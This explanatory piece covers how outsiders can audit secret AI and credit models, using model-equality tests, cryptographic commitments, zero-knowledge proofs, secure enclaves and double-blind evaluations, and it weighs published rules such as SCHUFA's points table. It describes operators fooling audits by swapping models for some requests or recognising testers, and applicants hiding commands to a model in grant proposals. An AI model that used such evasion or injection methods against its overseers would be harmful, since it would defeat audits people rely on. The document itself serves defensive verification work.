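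Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI widened its legal promise in 2024 to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can adopt, and applied it to its own systems. These policies are voluntary, so a company can withdraw them, and a developer's promise doesn't bind a lender that uses its model.

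Laws that protect outside testers mostly cover people who look for security flaws. Belgium introduced such protection in 2023 and Portugal in December 2025, both on conditions such as prompt reporting. That same month, Britain's security minister said the government was working on a similar defence. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent civil lawsuits. None of these measures clearly covers someone who submits invented loan applications to find out whether a lender treats immigrants unfairly, because an unfair rule is not a security flaw.

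The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study risks to society. A platform can object that a request endangers trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. The Act also entitles researchers to data that is public on a platform, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. An independent researcher who suspects our lender has no equivalent right, and would have to either persuade an authority to investigate or collect the refusal letters it sent to applicants.

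## Can a company prove facts about a model without showing it?

An auditor who inspects the lender's formula in March cannot tell whether the lender still uses it in June. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can exploit this: it can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap models for particular inputs, or change the model after the audit. The lender could show its auditor a formula without the address rule and keep applying the rule to real applicants.

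The lender may also be deceived. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service, which passes requests to AI models and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. A lender that rented its language model through such a service could test one model and unknowingly use another.

### Comparing the answers of two services

A tester can send the same cases to the audited service and the public one and compare the results. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single mismatch in the results proves that the two services differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because random cases can miss a rare difference.

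A language model's replies vary between runs, so a tester has to compare whole sets of replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to two services and calculates how far apart the two sets of replies are. Then the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, and repeats the split many times. If the real sets are further apart than 95% of the random ones, the services probably run different models or settings.

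An operator can defeat this test by cheating only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a service answered 20% of requests with a substitute model, and the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest service. The test also rarely detected when a service ran a smaller model at reduced numerical precision, which saves money. It can also flag an honest service, because different software can produce different replies from the same weights.

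*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid false alarms by first measuring how much replies vary across legitimate set-ups. It then counts the replies that a reference copy of the model would have been very unlikely to produce. Outsiders have such a copy only if the developer has published the weights. No method that compares replies works if the operator recognises the tester and sends the tester's requests to the audited model.

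### Committing to a model

A cryptographic commitment ties an operator to one model without disclosing it. The lender would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the weights 2, −15 and 3 and the threshold 60 into a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes this fingerprint.
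3. The auditor examines the file in confidence, recomputes the fingerprint and states it in the audit report.
4. If a dispute arises later, a judge who receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and see whether the lender has changed anything.

The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. It is also hiding, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal the file. A model as small as the lender's needs the random number to stay hidden. If each of its four numbers could take 101 values, there would be only about 104 million combinations, and without the random number a rival could compute the fingerprint of each one until it found a match.

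The refused applicant can't tell from a commitment alone whether the lender used the committed formula in their case. The lender could show it did by opening the file, but that would disclose the weights.

### Proving that the rule gave 45

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The lender wants to prove that its committed weights give an applicant with the inputs 30, 2 and 5 a score of 45, which is below 60. It can disclose the threshold and keep the weights secret. For this proof, it needs a type of commitment that others can add up without opening it. A simplified version, with small numbers, works like this:

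1. The lender picks a secret random "mask" for each weight, say 17, 4 and 8, and commits to the masks. It also states the score the masks would give the applicant, which is 17 × 30 + 4 × 2 + 8 × 5 = 558.
2. The applicant's software picks a random number, say 6.
3. The lender replies with each mask plus six times the corresponding weight, which gives 29, −86 and 26.
4. The software calculates 29 × 30 − 86 × 2 + 26 × 5 = 828 and compares it with 558 + 6 × 45, which is also 828. It also checks that the three replies fit the commitments.

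If the committed weights really gave the applicant 47 points, the lender could pass the last check only by guessing the applicant's random number before stating the masks' score. Real systems choose from so many numbers that a correct guess is practically impossible. The masks are also so large that the replies look random whatever the weights are. Most systems derive the number from a hash of the lender's own messages, so the lender needs no exchange with the applicant and can attach the proof to the refusal letter as a file.

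The proof hides only what the answer doesn't reveal. A rival who collected four suitable scores could still work out the formula from the scores alone. A lender worried about copying could withhold the score and prove only that it was below the threshold.

A neural network needs many more steps. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that the operator writes the entire computation as equations between whole numbers. For curved functions, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The operator also has to account for every intermediate value, which is the main reason these proofs take so much computation.

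### Proving an explanation or a fairness result

Yadav and colleagues applied these techniques to LIME. The lender commits in advance to its model and to LIME's settings, so it can't try several neighbourhood widths and send the most convenient result. It could still steer the explanation if it chose LIME's random variants itself, so the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the variants. The proof covers the model's prediction for each variant and the line that LIME fits to those predictions.

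The researchers tested this on three datasets, including German Credit, with small neural networks and 300 variants per explanation. Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proofs were no larger than about 13 kilobytes. A lender with a similarly small model could practically do this for every refusal. Using LIME's default of 5,000 variants would take longer because it requires many more predictions.

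A developer can also prove how a secret model performed on a benchmark, including on tests for bias. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this. Our lender could prove that its committed formula gave the same decision to both applicants in each of 1,000 pairs.

Another approach bounds the model's output over whole ranges of inputs, so the guarantee also covers inputs nobody tested. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) use it in *Azkaban* to certify individual fairness, which requires the model to treat similar people similarly. They also found that earlier protocols ignored some rounding errors, so a certificate could be correct for the idealised model but wrong for the one that ran.

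In principle, proofs could also make explanations more informative. For example, the lender could tell an applicant the most that each extra €1,000 can change the score. This limit helps only if the applicant trusts it, and the lender could prove it from the committed weights.

### How large a model can be

Proofs for large language models became much faster in 2026. The table gives proof times for 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The figures for zkLLM and the company Attestable come from Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different processors, so the times are a rough guide to how long proofs take and can't be used to rank the methods.

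| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 390 seconds | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | About 19 seconds | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | About 23 seconds | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |

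The largest model in the table is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released with open weights. It uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Before FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic partners released in November 2026, proving 1,000 tokens from this model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

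Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The operator must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes. Anyone can then check a proof in about 17 seconds without a graphics processor. With this much overhead, an operator could prove selected replies from a very large model but could hardly prove all of them.

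An operator may only need to prove a sample of its replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add less than 10% to its computing costs. If an operator secretly used another model for 20% of its replies, which the statistical test above could not detect, an auditor who picked 30 replies at random and demanded a proof of each complete reply would have only a 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of missing all the substitutes. The operator would have to record its replies before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

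The two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, each fall short of this in a different way. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, the most likely next one after a given text. It doesn't check the random choices a model makes at higher temperatures, and it doesn't detect when the operator has cut a reply short. Sable checks the complete reply, including the random choices, which depend on a number the customer supplies. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable is suitable mainly for models whose weights are already public.

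Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs about a converted version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On one set of texts, Sable's version predicted the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The proof describes exactly what customers receive only if the operator serves the converted version.

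Mistakes in the software are another risk. FlashProve's team used a computer to check the mathematical proofs of the protocol's security, but the team does not promise that the protocol in those proofs matches the published description and the running program.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes less computation than a full proof. The operator commits to every intermediate value, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. For a language model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. A single spot check can miss cheating, so the method works best when an operator faces many checks and a penalty for failing one. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

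### Letting the auditor's program visit the model

An auditor can also send a program to run on the company's model and receive only approved results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe software for this from the non-profit OpenMined. In a 2023 trial, the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data of the same form. The researchers used the invented data to write their program, which Dailymotion reviewed and ran on the real data. The researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

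Dailymotion could have refused the question, and the researchers had to trust that it had uploaded the right data. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that can compel companies to accept important research.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor, removes some of this need for trust. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a built-in secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Outsiders can check the signature before they send any data, a procedure called remote attestation. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave runs the model at nearly normal speed.

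Enclaves can keep both the model and the auditor's questions secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for secure audits let the model's owner see the tests. An owner who has seen them can train the next model to pass. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed an audit that hid both sides' material, but they used an old public model (GPT-2) and public biology questions.

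*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such test with a company's secret model and an evaluator's secret questions. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the evaluator was AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, working with the industry body MLCommons. AVERI's questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Google sent the encrypted weights, and AVERI sent the encrypted questions, into an enclave on Google's cloud service. AVERI then decrypted the model's replies and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own secret questions about harmful content in the local context.

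The trial shows that two organisations can do this with assets they want to protect, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends, which it knowingly accepted. In theory, the cloud company can read the data only if it conspires with the chip's manufacturer. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's report. Google also kept some of its code secret, so AVERI could not check whether that code copied the questions.

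The model ran on a single graphics processor, and larger models would need many connected enclaves. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The trial also didn't show that the public gets the model AVERI tested. To show this, Google would have to commit to the tested weights and either prove that its public service uses them or let an enclave certify it.

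### A design for grant applications

Public bodies have a similar problem when they use AI to help assess people. In April 2026, Bicakci, in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposed a design for research funders. A funder may want to hide its scoring rules so that applicants don't write for the model. A rejected applicant may want evidence that the funder followed the rules it had adopted. The design has four main steps:

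1. The funder publishes a signed list of fingerprints for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software.
2. When a proposal arrives, the funder records the fingerprint of the original file. It then removes invisible text and other places where an applicant could hide commands to the model, and records anything suspicious.
3. An enclave certifies what it has loaded, scores the cleaned proposal, and signs a dated record that links the proposal, the model, the rules and the scores.
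4. The funder stores this record in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a human panel decides on the grant.

An appeal board could then confirm that the approved model and rules scored the applicant's own proposal, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The board would have to repeat the clean-up on the original file, because that step happens outside the enclave and could drop a paragraph from the proposal.

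Bicakci recommends that someone other than the funder keep the list of approved fingerprints. The log should also include every run. Otherwise, since a language model's scores can vary between runs, a funder could run a proposal ten times and file only the score it preferred.

Bicakci reports no trial of the design, and chose enclaves partly because zero-knowledge proofs took too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. FlashProve weakened that argument seven months later, although enclaves still need far less computation. Unlike enclaves, proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. If a manufacturer's keys leak or its chips have an undiscovered flaw, an attacker may be able to forge an enclave's report.

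### What a valid proof leaves open

Each proof covers only the decision it is attached to. The lender could commit to a fair formula, attach proofs to some letters and use another formula for everyone else. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a proof for every refusal, or for a random sample that the lender can't predict. Each time the lender retrains its model, it has to publish a new commitment, and the auditor has to test the new model.

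The operator may also choose a convenient statement to prove. Our lender could prove that nationality never enters its formula, even though the points for years at an address put recent immigrants at a disadvantage. It could also prove equal treatment on 1,000 pairs of wealthy applicants who would all get their loans anyway. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the test cases after the lender has committed to its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the work of repeated audits of this kind, because the developer has to commit to its published weights only once.

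A correct calculation can also start from wrong data. The lender's proof that the inputs 30, 2 and 5 give 45 points is valid even if a clerk entered one missed payment twice, so the applicant still has to check the record.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a company from training its model to produce harmless-looking explanations of biased decisions. A correctly computed explanation may still be uninformative, for the reasons given earlier.

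Suppose someone with an income of €15,000, four missed payments and one year at their address scores −27 and is refused. Every similar applicant is refused too, so if LIME is given only decisions, it assigns all three inputs a weight of zero. The lender could attach a valid proof to that explanation, but the applicant would learn nothing from the explanation. Yadav and colleagues therefore also built a version that searches for a nearby case with the opposite result and explains the model there. Its proofs took nearly five minutes, about four times as long as those for ordinary LIME.

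## Would a simple published rule do better than explaining a secret one?

A lender that commits to its formula, proves every score and lets auditors work through an enclave is doing a lot of work to keep four numbers secret. It could instead print them on the application form, so that applicants could calculate their own scores and auditors could study the rule without submitting queries.

### The case for readable models

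Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called for readable models to replace black boxes in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

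Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate. Data about people are noisy, so many different models usually predict about equally well, and some of them may be simple. One of her examples is a list of three if-then rules that uses only age, sex and earlier offences. It predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret program in Loomis's case.

Later evidence supports Rudin for tabular data, meaning data arranged in rows and columns, like a loan file. In 2024, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven readable models, which add up a separate curve for each input, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But an average over benchmarks can't show whether a readable model would be as accurate for a particular lender. Rudin suggested requiring organisations that introduce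 a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives were. That would help, although an operator that prefers its black box has little reason to search hard for a good alternative.

A readable model can still be secret, as the lender's formula is. Readability helps the lender's staff and auditors, and the proofs discussed earlier show that explanations of simple models rule out more. But an applicant can't check a refusal against a rule the lender won't disclose.

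### What a published rule costs

Some tasks don't suit a short rule. For example, a single pixel in a medical scan means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a useful table that assigns points to individual pixels.

A published rule is also easier to game. Suppose the lender publishes its formula and never checks how long applicants have lived at their address. It approves 900 honest applicants, and 45 of them (5%) default. It also approves 100 people it would otherwise have refused, because each falsely claims five extra years at their address and gains 15 points. If 20 of them default, the overall default rate rises to 6.5% (65 of 1,000). The lender can ask for proof, which costs money, or give time at an address less weight, which may make the formula less accurate.

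A rival can copy a published formula for free. This matters less for our lender than for a company that has spent years developing a complex model and has no other advantage, because three counterfactuals already reveal the lender's rule.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

On 17 March 2026, after years of litigation over its secret scores, SCHUFA introduced a score that people can add up by hand. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, says that twelve criteria replaced about 250 data attributes. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the old number of attributes at about 100. The table is based on the list in Jäger (2026), *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*.

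| Criterion | Points | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | People with none on record |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | Over two years, or no credit line |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | None |
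| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | None or one |
| New instalment loans in the past year | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | Up to three years, or no loan |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | People who have repaid one properly |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | People who have either |
| Identity check | 0–38 | People whose identity a business has checked |

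SCHUFA's scores range from 100 to 999. If someone has an unpaid default on record, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the business about the default.

A hypothetical tenant moved three months ago after 20 years at one address. They have a spotless payment record, a 20-year-old bank account, a 15-year-old credit card, no loans and a verified identity. A phone company and an online shop have each made an enquiry, more than 28 days apart. The tenant's SCHUFA score is 812, down from 934 before the move and the enquiries. The new address lowered it by 94 points and the second enquiry by 28, since SCHUFA gives 99 points for one enquiry and 71 for two. The total loss of 122 points is larger than the 112 points the tenant would have lost for a default settled two years ago.

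Anyone can find such comparisons in the table and ask SCHUFA to defend them. A newcomer to Germany who pays every bill on time can still miss out on up to 244 points because their address, bank contract and credit card are too new. SCHUFA defends the address criterion much as it did in the Bayreuth case, by pointing to more frequent payment problems. Outsiders would need the data on defaults to judge whether that justifies giving the criterion 94 points.

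Consumers can see their data and score in a free account, which SCHUFA updates every quarter. They can also use the table to check some of the company's statements about the score. For example, SCHUFA says enquiries now carry about 20% of the weight, half as much as in its old score for banks. In the table, the two enquiry criteria account for 216 of 999 points, or 22%.

### What consumers still cannot see

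SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. That may be a fair description of the points, but many businesses still use its old scores. SCHUFA said about 25% of its score customers were using the new score and expected about 50% by the end of 2026. Huertas reports that the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. An applicant may therefore see a good new score in their account while a bank refuses them because of an old one.

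At the end of September, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also has other scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) adds that businesses can get extra credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it lacks transparency. The trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, in *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), argues that the special scores weaken the promise of transparency. The criticism is justified wherever one of these scores decides the outcome, because the public points can't explain it. Banks may also weigh income and other facts that SCHUFA's points leave out.

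Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026), under a new section of Germany's data protection act. In June, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) had asked in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) whether the new rules would reliably cover every external credit score.

The federation also collected complaints from the first months. One man had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts but scored only 695. The table partly explains this, because no criterion counts savings. Other people wanted to know why their rating had fallen when the system changed, which the table can't explain while the old formula is secret. Another man could see that SCHUFA had the wrong age for his address, but it would correct the entry only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

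### Accuracy and gaming since the launch

SCHUFA says 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class under its new score, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. These figures measure how closely the new score matches the old one, not how well either predicts defaults. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says tests by its business customers confirmed high accuracy. Huertas gives no figures from these tests and advises firms to check whether they need additional data.

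Tests on past borrowers can't measure gaming, because those borrowers didn't know the rule. Defaults can take a year or two to appear, and consumers have had access to the new score only since March 2026. A fair test of whether publication has weakened the score is therefore unlikely before 2028.

The consumer federation does report that some people feel forced to stay with their providers to protect their score. It warns that its cases can't show how common this is, and they also don't show that the score has become less accurate. SCHUFA gets most of its information from businesses, so people can't invent a longer history as they could with our lender. To raise their scores, they have to change what they do, and staying with an expensive bank to save points costs them money without making them more reliable. Several of the twelve criteria look more like mere signs than causes, a distinction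 König and colleagues draw.

### A regulator that can read only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, model the choice between simplicity and audits as a game between a regulator and a lender. The regulator can't take in a complex model in full. It sees only a summary, a linear surrogate that uses a few inputs. It has two options:

- It can demand full simplicity. The lender may then use only a linear formula with a few inputs, and the regulator controls all of its weights.
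- It can allow any model and fix only the weights in the summary. The lender complies with those and chooses the rest of the model to suit itself.

To compare the options, suppose the lender's most accurate score starts at 60 and moves up or down by 20 points for the payment record, 6 for time at the address and 10 for a complicated pattern in the applicant's bank data. Each input raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half, independently of the other inputs. The regulator agrees with all of this except the address points, which it wants to remove because they disadvantage recent immigrants. The regulator can read the weight of only one input. Its loss is the average squared difference between the scores people get and the scores it wants them to get.

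| Policy | What goes wrong for the regulator | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula with the payment record only | The score misses the pattern in the bank data | 10² = 100 |
| Complex model, audit of the payment record | The address points remain | 6² = 36 |
| Complex model, audit of the address | Nothing | 0 |

Simplicity is the worst option here because the two sides mostly agree. It removes a small disagreement by throwing away a larger amount of useful information. In general, Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit is better if and only if

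smallest average of (*f*_L − *f*_R − *s*)² < smallest average of (*f*_R − *t*)²

Here *f*_L is the lender's preferred model, *f*_R is the regulator's, *s* is any formula the summary can express, and *t* is any simple formula the regulator could impose. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's preferred model that a simple formula can't capture. If the address were worth 12 points, auditing the payment record would leave a loss of 144, and imposing a simple formula would be better than that audit.

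The example also shows why tools that explain average behaviour are generally inefficient. Such a tool would pick the payment record, which accounts for most of the variation in scores, but the two sides already agree about it. A targeted audit examines the input they disagree about. When the concern is a gap between groups, the best inputs to audit are those that most strongly predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly.

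These results rest on specific assumptions:

- The lender cares only about accurate predictions, and both sides measure losses by squared error.
- The summary is a linear regression on a few inputs, and the lender's permitted models include at least those linear formulas.
- The regulator knows the statistical patterns in the data as well as the lender does.
- The two sides disagree about the right score for the same person. If they differ only in which population matters to them, a flexible model suits both without any audit, provided the data are plentiful and cover everyone the regulator cares about.

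The result about targeted audits also requires that the lender can otherwise choose any model. The rule for group gaps assumes that the regulator's penalty grows in proportion to the gap and that the groups' shares of the population are fixed. The whole comparison assumes that the summary describes the model in use, which earlier sections showed is hard to guarantee.

### The test on credit cards

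Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their simulated lender used more than 500 variables in a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple linear model | About 3.5 |
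| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted defaults much worse. The general summary removed most of the gap, so a tool that is inefficient in theory can still be very useful.

This is good evidence against crude models but weaker evidence against readable models in general. The simple model that Blattner and colleagues tested was a linear regression on a few variables. They did not test a points table like SCHUFA's, which gives separate values to different ranges of each input and so can follow curves that a straight line misses. They also inferred minority status from names and places of residence.

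### Which decisions suit which approach

A published rule suits credit scoring when an agency collects the data. Each input means something by itself, applicants can't easily falsify what businesses report, and a rival that copies the points still lacks the records. Our lender should also publish its rule once it checks addresses, because keeping it secret protects little. There is also a strong case for publishing the rules for public benefits and for university places awarded by points, because the body in charge has no competitors and people may reasonably want to dispute the rule itself.

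Card fraud is the clearest case for a secret model, because fraudsters could evade a published rule. The bank often learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent, so an auditor can measure the model's errors. Medical scans may need a complex model as well, but patients don't try to manipulate their scans, so the only reason to keep that model secret is commercial.

It is less clear whether a simple published rule is better for mortgages. A small gain in accuracy is worth a lot on a large loan, but a wrong refusal also does more harm. A bank that wants a complex model could publish how much worse the best readable alternative performed and let a regulator audit the model for specific harms. Without an audit, the case for a complex model is much weaker. In the example above, an unaudited lender would keep its address points, and the regulator should insist on the simple formula as soon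 as those points exceed 10. The real limit is probably lower, because the calculation leaves out the value of letting applicants check a refusal.
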